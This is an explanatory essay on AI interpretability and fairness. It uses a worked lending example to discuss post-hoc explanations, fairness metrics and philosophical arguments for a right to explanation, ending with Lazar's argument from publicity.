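# Interpretability as a requirement of fair and trustworthy AI, and the use of explanations to rationalise bias

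## What does it mean to require that an AI system be interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrives at its outputs. It matters most when those outputs are used to make decisions about people. Lenders use statistical models to approve or decline credit, employers use them to filter job applications, and some courts consult scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many philosophers, lawmakers and engineers hold that such systems must be explainable, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they are fair or hold anyone to account for them. Explainability and fairness are now commonly linked. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a count in which 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. Critics reply that explanations are often unnecessary, and that an explanation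 produced after the decision can make an unjust system look just.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. In each group, 75% meet the lender's income standard (600 people in A and 150 in B). The lender's model approves all 600 in A but only 90 of the 150 in B, declining the other 60 because of the district they live in. It declines everyone below the income standard. The approval rate is therefore 75% in A and 45% in B. District is a proxy here, a feature that stands in for another, namely group membership. The applicants are the decision subjects, the people the model decides about, and those it declines learn only that they were declined.

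### Opacity by secrecy and by complexity

A system is opaque when people cannot know the grounds of its decisions. The reason may be secrecy, as when a lender refuses to publish its model, a refusal that trade secrecy law often protects. The model may also be too complex to explain. A neural network, for example, consists of simple units, and a computer adjusts the strengths of the connections between them during training. Even the engineers who built it may be unable to state the grounds of its decisions. Often both reasons apply. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* describes IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers as an input to firing decisions. An outside company had built the model, which was both complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why the city had fired them.

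Disclosure ends secrecy but does not necessarily make a system understandable. A lender that publishes its model's several million connection strengths gives applicants nothing they can use. Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a property of the system or to the state of knowledge of the person who faces it. A scorecard that its designer easily understands can be opaque to the applicant, so a demand for interpretability is incomplete unless it specifies who should be able to understand the system.

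### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to deal with complexity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can read how it turns inputs into outputs. An example is a scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for late payments. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs, and cites interpretability as a motive. The alternative is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

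Post-hoc explanations take several forms. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the complex one. For example, the rule "approve everyone who meets the income standard" matches the lender's model in 940 of the 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 94%. A feature-importance score gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For a declined applicant, the scores might be minus 0.8 for district and plus 0.3 for income. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "had you lived in another district, we would have approved your loan". The surrogate in this example leaves out the district, and such omissions make it possible to create a false impression that a model is fair, which is called fairwashing.

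Explanations also differ in scope. The surrogate above describes the whole model, while the counterfactual concerns one applicant. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, builds a surrogate for a single decision. It queries the complex model about similar cases and fits a small linear model to the outputs. For a diagnosis of flu, the result might be a short list such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue. Such an explanation holds only for cases close to the original. Lipton makes the same point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect its classification. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. A decision subject usually wants an explanation of the one decision, but no explanation given to one declined applicant in group B would reveal that 59 others were also declined.

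Lipton warned that researchers were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several demands. Some people wanted grounds for trust, or hints about causes. Others wanted assurance that a model would hold up under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a way to check whether the model's decisions were ethical. Lipton argued that these demands all reflect a gap between the score on which engineers train a model and what people care about once it is in use. For example, a model for pneumonia patients assigned a lower risk of death to those who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The prediction was accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered those patients' risk. Similarly, a high accuracy score is little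 assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable are just as varied. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, give each part an intuitive meaning, or prove that training will converge on a unique solution. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. For instance, a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, although its training is much better understood. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition, and anyone who offers post-hoc explanations to state their purpose and show that they achieve it. The essay's contribution is conceptual, and it contains no experiment. Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may end up, on purpose or by accident, with plausible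 but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have attributed choices to "leadership" or "originality", which disguised racial or gender discrimination.

### Rule, code and run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what is known about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. At the lender, it would mean knowing that the model checks income and then marks down applicants from certain districts. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, such as which module looks up the district and how the result affects the rest of the calculation. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data. It would include knowing which years of repayment records set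 the penalty for a district, or whether a clerk had mistyped the applicant's address.

Creel mainly argues that each kind can exist without the others. An engineer can trace every unit of a small neural network and still not know what rule the network has learned. Conversely, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but it took a comparison of the packages' results to expose coding errors the field had overlooked.

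The case most relevant to fairness is the risk scores that some American courts use in bail and sentencing. These scores often draw on the number of prior arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the count carries that bias into the score. A defendant could read both the rule and the code and find no fault in either, because the fault lies in how the data were produced, which only run transparency exposes. This is a serious limit on interpretable models too, because even a short scorecard can rest on records that nobody outside the institution has seen.

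Post-hoc methods fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Creel credits LIME with some functional transparency because it identifies features that matter to a particular decision, but concedes that the original system never uses LIME's short list of features to decide. An explanation can therefore describe a model's outputs around one case accurately and still give a wrong picture of the process that produced them.

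### Causes, motives and justifications

Even if we knew everything about the program, we would still need to know what kind of explanation the applicant wants. *The Right to Explanation* distinguishes causal, intentional and normative explanations. A causal explanation cites what produced the outcome, such as a penalty for the applicant's district that outweighed her income. An intentional explanation cites the reasons for which an agent acted. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is a cause but not a motive. In the lender's case, it is natural to look for motives among the managers who let the model use districts, perhaps to reduce losses or to keep group B out. A normative explanation states the rule and the reasons that are supposed to justify it, for instance "we decline applicants from districts with many defaults, because past defaults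 there predict future losses".

The post-hoc methods described above provide causal explanations at best. A score of minus 0.8 for district does not justify a lender's considering district at all, and an applicant who wants to dispute the policy needs that justification.

### Fair outcomes and fair processes

Fairness has competing definitions of its own. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out the main ones. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group:

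P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

Equalised odds requires equal rates among people who are alike in the quality that the model should detect:

P(approve | A, qualified) = P(approve | B, qualified)

P(approve | A, unqualified) = P(approve | B, unqualified)

If meeting the income standard counts as being qualified, the lender's figures are these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
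| Qualified | 600 | 150 |
| Approved | 600 | 90 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 75% | 45% |
| Approval rate, qualified | 100% | 60% |
| Approval rate, unqualified | 0% | 0% |

The lender fails both tests. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats it as a warning sign when one group's approval rate is below 80% of the other's, since 45 is only 60% of 75. The example simplifies reality by giving both groups the same share of qualified people. Ferrara recounts that Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova proved that when the shares differ, no model can satisfy equalised odds and also give equally reliable predictions for each group, except in highly restrictive cases.

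An outcome audit compares decisions or errors across groups without looking at how the system decides, so anyone with the figures in the table can carry one out. It detects disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to one group. Disparate treatment, in which the decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, is a matter of process. Ferrara counts indirect dependence through proxies as unequal treatment, which would include the lender's use of districts whatever the reason for it. American regulators and lawyers tend to tie disparate treatment to intent, and on that reading the answer depends on why the lender uses districts.

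A lender can produce equal outcomes and still treat people unequally. Suppose the lender also declined 240 qualified applicants in A because they had recently changed jobs. The approval rate would then be 45% in both groups, and 60% among qualified applicants in each. The lender would pass both tests, but the 60 people in B would still have lost their loans because of where they live.

In the United States the distinction became more important in practice in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer credit, issued a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer supports claims of disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July, by which time the bureau was already looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary. Disparate impact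 claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, so Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two civil-society organisations sued over the changes on 29 October. If the rule stands, a gap of 30 percentage points will not by itself put a personal lender in breach of the federal credit statute, and much more will depend on how and why the model declined those 60 people.

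### Trust and warranted trust

Supporters of interpretability often say it builds trust, but trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues start from a definition of trust between people: one party trusts another when it believes the other will act in its interest and accepts vulnerability to the other's actions. They add that trust in an AI system always concerns a particular commitment. A loan officer may have good grounds to trust the model to predict defaults but none to trust it to treat A and B alike.

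Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) treats some trust as appropriate but unwarranted, as when an officer relies on a sound model because its screen looks professional and is right by luck. Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust, reasoning that a person can observe and behaviour that a person can test. Explanations help people observe the reasoning, and outcome audits test the behaviour. Applicants can seldom inspect either themselves, so their trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that the system, or the institution behind it, deserves it.

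### Three claims about explanation and fairness

People who demand interpretable AI for the sake of fairness may be making any of three claims. One is that explanation is part of fair treatment. *The Right to Explanation* defends a version of this claim because people subject to powerful institutions need to be able to follow the rules, contest mistakes and speak up for their own interests. On this view, even the 50 applicants in B who were correctly found to fall short of the income standard have a complaint if the lender doesn't explain its decision.

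A different claim is that people need explanations to know whether treatment is fair. The table counts against the simplest form of this claim, because a tally of approvals showed the gap between the groups before anyone had looked inside the model. The tally did not show the role of the district, and it is uncertain whether a post-hoc explanation would. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) holds that post-hoc methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

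The remaining claim is that people need explanations to hold someone to account. Some person or committee at the lender let the model use districts, and accountability requires them to answer for that choice and repair the harm. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Even if the lender published its rule about districts, the 60 applicants would still need a regulator, a court or an appeals office with the authority to overturn it.

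## Why might a person be owed an explanation of a decision about them?

Explaining a loan refusal does not reverse it, and some rejected applicants have no case for a loan anyway. Anyone who claims that the lender still owes these applicants an explanation must therefore say what the applicants lose without one. Philosophers have given four main answers. People may need explanations to speak up for themselves. They may also be owed explanations because they handed over their data on trust. Withholding an explanation may fail to respect a person's autonomy. Finally, a decision-maker who relies on a system that nobody understands may not have given the person proper consideration. These answers differ on who can claim an explanation and what it must contain, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

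### Speaking up for oneself

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from a general account of rights that she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right limits what people in power may do at their own discretion. Because such limits are a burden, a proposed right has to meet three conditions:

1. It protects a weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat.
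2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its cost is tolerable, in the sense that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", which covers several abilities. Representation is the ability to present one's interests and values to those who make the rules. Agency is the ability to adjust one's behaviour to the rules to reach one's goals. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.

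Josef K., in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. Police officers arrest him on his thirtieth birthday, nobody tells him the charge, and a year later the authorities execute him. He could not have avoided punishment by obeying the law, because he does not know what it requires, and he cannot show his innocence without a charge to answer. Vredenburgh compares him with the Washington teachers whom the city fired partly because of their IMPACT scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify a measure they could not explain. Teachers who do not know what the score rewards cannot improve it or point out errors in it.

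Vredenburgh argues that the interest becomes weighty in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others, and knowledge is so scattered that even well-meaning managers know little about the people the rules affect. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, or if it distributes goods they cannot reasonably do without. Private lenders can therefore qualify, as can courts and welfare offices. She argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people under them can advocate for themselves.

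One objection to the second condition is that people may need only some evidence of wrongdoing to hold an institution to account, and this is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this objection on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory.

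The friend's remark was enough for the Behms, but Vredenburgh thinks that most applicants in the same position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained. Non-experts often struggle to see what is wrong with using a particular feature. For instance, some employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score will probably not know that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that the link is doubtful. She needs to know the reason for the rule before she can challenge it. This is plausible, but Vredenburgh has no figures on how often people complain with and without being given reasons, and the case might equally support giving everyone a lawyer.

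The abilities call for different kinds of explanation, and representation and accountability need a normative one. Vredenburgh's example is the American practice of asking the public to comment on proposed regulations. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission consulted on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data equally. If the commission had only asked whether providers should do so, most people could have said little that was useful. When a notice sets out a proposed rule and the case for it, people can think through the reasoning and dispute it.

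To exercise agency, people need an unusual kind of causal explanation. Vredenburgh prefers to tell loan applicants what generally leads people to repay and what rule the lender uses, so that they know which improvements the lender will count. The counterfactual "had you lived in another district, we would have approved your loan" instead describes how to change the model's output. Vredenburgh's approach discourages applicants from chasing a proxy, such as by moving to another district, which would not make them any better at repaying.

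Knowing the rule behind a decision does not always tell a person what to do about it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates language models' explanations of denied requests in a setting where fully inspectable rules make the decision. It finds that an explanation can be faithful to those rules and still leave the person with no way to change the outcome. An explanation meant to support a person's agency must therefore also be one they could act on successfully.

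The third condition concerns cost. A simple explanation may leave out what people need, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid both problems but would be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free access to experts who can interpret it and argue on their behalf. She also relies largely on these experts to address the worry that simplified explanations mislead.

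People lost such help when the US state of Indiana tried automating decisions on welfare eligibility. They received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate", but could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns. If 20 of the 60 qualified applicants whom the lender declined in group B had gone to the same adviser, she could have seen that they met the income standard and lived in the same few districts.

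### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's notorious automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, is Vredenburgh's main evidence that a high-level rule can be enough. The system looked for people whose income had been too high for the benefits they received. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the system assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly.

Take a fruit picker who earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Her real income is $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and zero in each of the other 13. The system's estimate is

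$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 per fortnight

for the whole year. It concludes that she was earning $1,000 a fortnight while she claimed benefits as someone with no income, and it sends her a demand for money she does not owe. (Vredenburgh describes the system as dividing by 24, although a year has 26 fortnights. The flaw is the same either way.) Many benefit claimants have seasonal or insecure work, so the system issued many false debts.

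Campaigners made the averaging method public. According to Vredenburgh, people could then correct mistakes without knowing in detail why the system had sent them a notice. The fruit picker only needs to know about the averaging and have records of when she was paid. She does not need the code, and knowing what any official had intended would not help her.

Robodebt is a good example because the error was in the rule itself, so one disclosure could help everyone with uneven earnings. If a clerk had instead mistyped one claimant's income, the published rule would have looked sensible, and the claimant would have needed what Creel calls run transparency. Robodebt is good evidence that people can use a rule once they know it, but they learned this one from campaigners. A duty to explain would have required the government to explain the rule before it sent the notices.

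### What consent leaves open

People often agree to let companies use their data when no one can predict how it will be used. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), Kim and Routledge argue that such consent is incomplete without an assurance of trust, and that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards contributes uniquely to that assurance. They conclude that a right to later explanation helps to complete the consent in a way that nothing else does.

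The first premise depends on what consent involves. When a patient consents to an operation, she permits the surgeon to do a particular thing, as described to her, so informed consent already includes an explanation in advance. A company that uses machine learning can offer only a limited one. It can tell a customer that it will use her data to set credit limits, but it often cannot say which data the system will use or what it will infer from them, because the system is meant to find patterns that nobody specified. Kim and Routledge consider it poor consent if she simply accepts whatever happens, because she has little idea what she is agreeing to.

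Kim and Routledge draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on consent in medicine to argue that asking for consent resembles making a promise. A company that asks for a customer's consent invites her to trust that it will follow the rules in situations neither of them can foresee, and so becomes answerable to her. It cannot promise that nothing will go wrong, but it can commit to responding responsibly if something does. Kim and Routledge present this as a conceptual claim about what consent presupposes, and do not claim that customers think about it in these terms.

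They derive two rights from it. One is a right to a "remedial" explanation for people whom a company has harmed or wronged. Their example is a couple, David and Jamie Hansson, who applied in 2019 for the Apple Card, a credit card developed by Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs. David's credit limit was twenty times Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and the bank said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge argue that money alone would not settle such a complaint, because without an explanation nobody can identify who is responsible or what needs correcting, and a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

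Kim and Routledge treat Jamie Hansson's case as discrimination, which one couple's credit limits cannot establish. That uncertainty helps their argument, because she needed an explanation to find out whether the bank had wronged her. The other right they argue for, to an "updating" explanation, meets this need because people can claim it without showing harm. For example, a jobseeker who has read that algorithms can discriminate may ask how a job-search site has been using her data. Similarly, in medicine, if a patient agreed to have tissue removed, researchers should ask the patient again before putting it to a new use. Trust should respond to evidence, and a person who agreed years ago needs new evidence to decide whether to keep agreeing.

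Kim and Routledge also show what such explanations could contain. In a linear model, the score of person *i* is a weighted sum of that person's characteristics:

y_i = β_1 x_i1 + β_2 x_i2 + … + β_K x_iK

Here each x is a characteristic, such as income, and each β is its weight in the model. A generic explanation lists the characteristics with the largest weights. A specific explanation lists those with the largest impact on this person, where impact is the weight multiplied by the person's value for that characteristic. The two lists can differ. In the invented example below, a value of zero means the applicant is average, and a negative value means below average.

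| Characteristic | Weight (β) | Applicant's value (x) | Impact (βx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Length of credit history | 0.3 | −3.0 | −0.9 |

The generic explanation ranks income first, but this applicant's short credit history took three times as many points off her score as her income did. If she knew only the general weights, she would work on her income rather than her credit history. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that many models are nonlinear and much harder to summarise. They add that a list of large weights would be inadequate if it hid a model's use of correlations to discriminate against women.

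Critics might ask why the argument relies on trust, since people with a right to withdraw their data and a right to redress would need explanations to exercise those rights anyway. Kim and Routledge agree that exercising these rights requires explanations, but think that trust explains why people have them.

The argument's main limit is that it depends on consent. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its justification where consent is unnecessary or can justifiably be dispensed with. A court does not ask a defendant's permission to sentence him, so the argument gives him little claim to an explanation, although he may need one more than anyone. In another respect, the argument applies more widely than Vredenburgh's, because it covers targeted advertising and other uses of data where the stakes for each person may be low.

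Explanations can also be unreliable signs of good faith, because a dishonest company can be just as ready to explain itself as an honest one. An explanation supports warranted trust only if somebody can catch a false one. Kim and Routledge themselves doubt that explanation can reform companies whose business depends on surveillance and manipulation. They defend it as a useful starting point because it can help customers discover that a company does not deserve their trust.

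### Knowing what shapes one's life

The argument from autonomy, which does not depend on consent, is that people need information about what shapes important parts of their lives in order to direct those lives by their own values. Automated systems now influence who gets a job or a home. Those who run the systems usually hold the relevant information, and on this view they fail to respect people's autonomy if they withhold it without good reason.

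The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job after a background report listed a drug charge against her. The charge was against another woman of the same name, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, which produced the report, had enough information to tell the two women apart, but its instant search did not use it. Taylor later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her.

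The other case concerns Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail lost the ability to speak, walk or care for himself in an accident in 2015. She wanted him to move in with her, and the manager of her apartment complex had him screened with a product called CrimSAFE. The manager refused him after CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying criminal record, though Mikhail had no criminal convictions. The screening company gave the manager no details, so the manager could not have told Arroyo what the record was.

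Philosophers who argue from autonomy distinguish two things that both women lacked. The first is practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values. It gives a person a claim to information if a system has restricted what she can do in an important part of her life and the information would help her correct or soften the effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge things she is responsible for, as a criminal record check does. Once Catherine Taylor knew that quick searches mixed up people with common names, she could warn employers or supply a better report of her own.

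Cognitive agency is the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it. Even if nothing could have brought Mikhail home, his mother had an interest in knowing that an automated check had barred him and had ignored his condition. A well-meant lie can wrong a person in the same way, by preventing her from understanding her own life, even if the truth would not have changed what she did. The argument from autonomy adds most to the argument from self-advocacy here. Vredenburgh values explanations because people can use them, but a person still has a claim to understand a decision after every appeal has failed. Meeting that claim may also require less detail, since a person can often judge how an institution has treated her without knowing how its software works.

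*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opacity can threaten autonomy even when an algorithm is sufficiently reliable and fair, because it can hide important ways of affecting the outcome. Suppose the lender stopped using districts and declined only people below its income standard. The 50 applicants in group B who fall short could not complain of error or unequal treatment. But if nobody told them about the standard, they could not plan to meet it.

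One objection is that this argument would also require an explanation whenever an algorithm affects an airfare or the music someone hears, which would be absurd. Its defenders reply that people have a claim to explanations only in significant parts of life, and that other considerations, such as the cost of supplying the information, can outweigh that claim. Another objection is that few people would read the explanations. But doctors must describe a treatment's risks even though few patients refuse treatment after hearing them. These replies are reasonable, but they leave it unclear how much cost or commercial secrecy it takes to outweigh a claim, which is often what a company and the person seeking an explanation disagree about.

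Information may also not be enough to restore a person's autonomy. One company that held false information about Catherine Taylor had a policy of not changing its records when people reported errors. She could explain what had gone wrong and still expect the next employer to receive the same report. Concern for autonomy therefore also supports a claim to have false data corrected.

### Proper consideration

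Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, focus on how a decision is made rather than on what people can do or understand once they have an explanation. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates those duties. They hold that these violations count heavily against opaque systems, but they do not claim that opaque systems are always wrong.

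Some of the duties are about evidence. *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* discusses accuracy, the failure to consider available evidence, and evidence that it would be immoral to use. Other duties are practical and concern the rules a decision-maker uses to get from the evidence to a decision.

Suppose a loan applicant encloses a letter showing that she missed three payments because she was in hospital, and the loan officer refuses her without opening it. He has wronged her even if the rest of her file would have led to the same refusal, and even if she never asks for his reasons. If the officer relies on a complex model instead, he may be unable to tell whether it gave the hospital stay any weight, or whether it used her district as a proxy for her ethnicity. If he cannot find out, he is making the decision without knowing whether her application has received proper consideration.

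On this view, the person who most needs to understand the system is the one who uses it. A clear and polite explanation to the applicant would not make up for the unopened letter. The duty also does not depend on whether she can follow the explanation or has time to appeal, so it protects people who would never exercise a right to explanation.

A common objection is that this holds machines to a double standard, since human judgement is opaque too. A loan officer who decides on a hunch may have no idea what caused it. Grant and colleagues address this objection, as do the other defenders of explanation. Vredenburgh applies her right to explanation to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses computers, and Kim and Routledge want companies that use algorithms to meet standards as strict as those in other regulated fields. The right response is to judge people and machines by the same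 standard, but then anyone who condemns the opaque model for failing to consider people properly must be willing to condemn the hunch as well.

### When the criteria emerge along the way

Some good decisions rest on something like a hunch. Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, use this fact against the argument from self-advocacy. They say that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. They argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in settings where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. A general duty to give such explanations would make decisions systematically worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right.

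The conflict could arise in hiring for an unusual post. A small museum wants someone to start an archive of local sound recordings. Nobody has held the post before, so the panel guesses at the criteria and scores two candidates out of ten on each.

| Criterion | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cataloguing | 8 | 6 |
| Sound engineering | 8 | 6 |
| Fundraising | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

During the interviews the panel realises that most of the recordings are in private homes, and that families will part with them only if they trust the archivist. Ben used to be a district nurse and knows many of these families. The panel chooses him, and we will assume he really is the better choice.

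Ana asks why she did not get the job. If the panel had bound itself to its scorecard, it could have given a true explanation that was easy to check, but it would have hired Ana, who was the wrong archivist for the museum. Because the panel used its judgement, it can only tell her that the trust of the families turned out to matter most. That may be what persuaded every member. It may also be that one member simply liked Ben and another disliked Ana's plans for the building, and neither could say how much this counted. Ana cannot check, because nobody scored the candidates for trustworthiness. She also could not have prepared for this criterion, because it did not exist when she applied.

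Cordasco and Véliz hold that AI systems face a similar trade-off. A model that learns from the careers of thousands of past employees may pick up combinations of traits that no recruiter had thought of. Restricting it to criteria written in advance would make its decisions easier to explain and check, but might discard the patterns that made it accurate.

Others doubt the right for related reasons. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), hold that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco and Véliz are less sweeping, since they accept that institutions sometimes owe people full explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

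### What a defender can answer

A defender of self-advocacy can first deny that the right covers Ana. Vredenburgh makes the right depend on what is at stake and on what the institution distributes. Nobody has a right to an explanation if little is at stake. If much is at stake and the institution imposes harms or controls things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. If the institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough. She notes that American law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal of credit, but requires employers to justify their hiring practices only when there is evidence of discrimination. One employer's refusal usually matters less than a lender's, because there are other employers. She also says explicitly that Behm's case does not show that employers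 owe explanations for most of their decisions.

This reply is fair, but a defender of the right who gives it concedes part of the objection, because the right then no longer covers every important decision, though Vredenburgh never meant it to. The remaining disagreement is about high-stakes decisions whose criteria are hard to state in advance. For those, the defender has to address the quality of the explanation.

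We could ask for less. Vredenburgh wants the rule and the reasons for it, and thinks accountability does not usually require the motives behind a particular decision. The museum could tell Ana which criteria it started with, why it changed them, and why the new one suits the post. It could even write down the new criterion and score both candidates on it before choosing, so that Ana had a record to check. This would take the panel more time, and it might have to start again if it learned something else from a later interview.

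A good reason for choosing Ben need not be the reason the panel chose him. If the member who simply liked him had decided the vote, the same letter to Ana would be a rationalisation, even though every statement in it about the post would be true. Vredenburgh proposes looking for statistical patterns across many decisions and demanding a justification when one appears. That could expose a large employer that keeps preferring the same kind of person, but a museum that hires one archivist in twenty years produces no pattern. In a case like this, Cordasco and Véliz seem to be right that self-advocacy requires more than an honest and competent panel can provide.

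In many other consequential decisions, explanation supports accuracy. A welfare office applies criteria that the legislature has already set, so it does not need to discover what counts as a fortnight's income. Robodebt's rule was simple to state and check, and publishing it helped people correct wrong decisions.

An explainable system may end up with fewer errors even if it is less accurate at first. Suppose an opaque system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 40 wrong, but the claimants cannot tell which. A simpler rule gets 50 wrong, but the claimants can check it and have 20 of the errors corrected, which leaves 30. These figures are invented, and the opaque system would do better if claimants got fewer than ten errors corrected. But they show that comparing the accuracy of two models before any appeals can give the wrong answer about which institution makes better decisions. The reply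 depends on people having a standard by which they can prove a mistake, and Ana, unlike the claimants, does not have one.

Credit lies in between. Whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact, but a lender's model has to learn what predicts repayment, and may find patterns that no loan officer would have listed. A defender can still insist that the lender state its main rules, even if the model loses some accuracy. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on its size and who bears it. A few more defaults spread over a large bank are easier to justify than a few more refusals for people who have nowhere else to borrow.

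Not all of the other arguments depend on self-advocacy. The claim to practical agency is the most vulnerable, because it too requires explanations people can act on. Kim and Routledge appeal to trust, which Cordasco and Véliz allow as a separate ground, but an explanation nobody can verify is a poor basis for trust as well. Duties of consideration are the easiest to apply to the museum. The panel may be unable to give Ana a full and checkable account of its judgement, but it can read her application, ask both her and Ben the question about the families, and leave out of the discussion anything that should not count against her.

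## Must power be explained before it can be legitimate and accountable?

If the museum owes anyone an explanation for hiring Ben, it owes one to Ana and perhaps to its trustees. Governments answer to more people. An Australian who had never claimed a benefit could still object to Robodebt, because officials ran the scheme in her name and with her taxes. Some political philosophers therefore argue that those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the people they make decisions about.

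### Lazar's argument from publicity

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) starts from the claim that people now use computational systems to govern. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution runs. A welfare agency governs when it uses software to decide who must repay a benefit, and so does a social media company when it uses software to police speech.

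Such systems can also concentrate power. American courts consult commercial risk scores such as COMPAS on bail. If the head of the company behind COMPAS told its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Lazar points out that in the past nobody could have had that influence without going through legislatures and courts.

Lazar separates the question of what power is for from the questions of how people exercise it and who they are. Procedural legitimacy concerns the "how" and proper authority the "who". A wise and benign dictator may pursue good ends and still have no business ruling. The argument then runs as follows:

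1. Some people use computational systems to govern others.
2. Governing power is permissible only if it is procedurally legitimate and has proper authority, unless some extremely valuable goal requires an exception.
3. Power meets these standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it does.
4. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

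It follows that people who govern with computational systems must generally be able to explain their decisions. The third premise, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement, is the most controversial.

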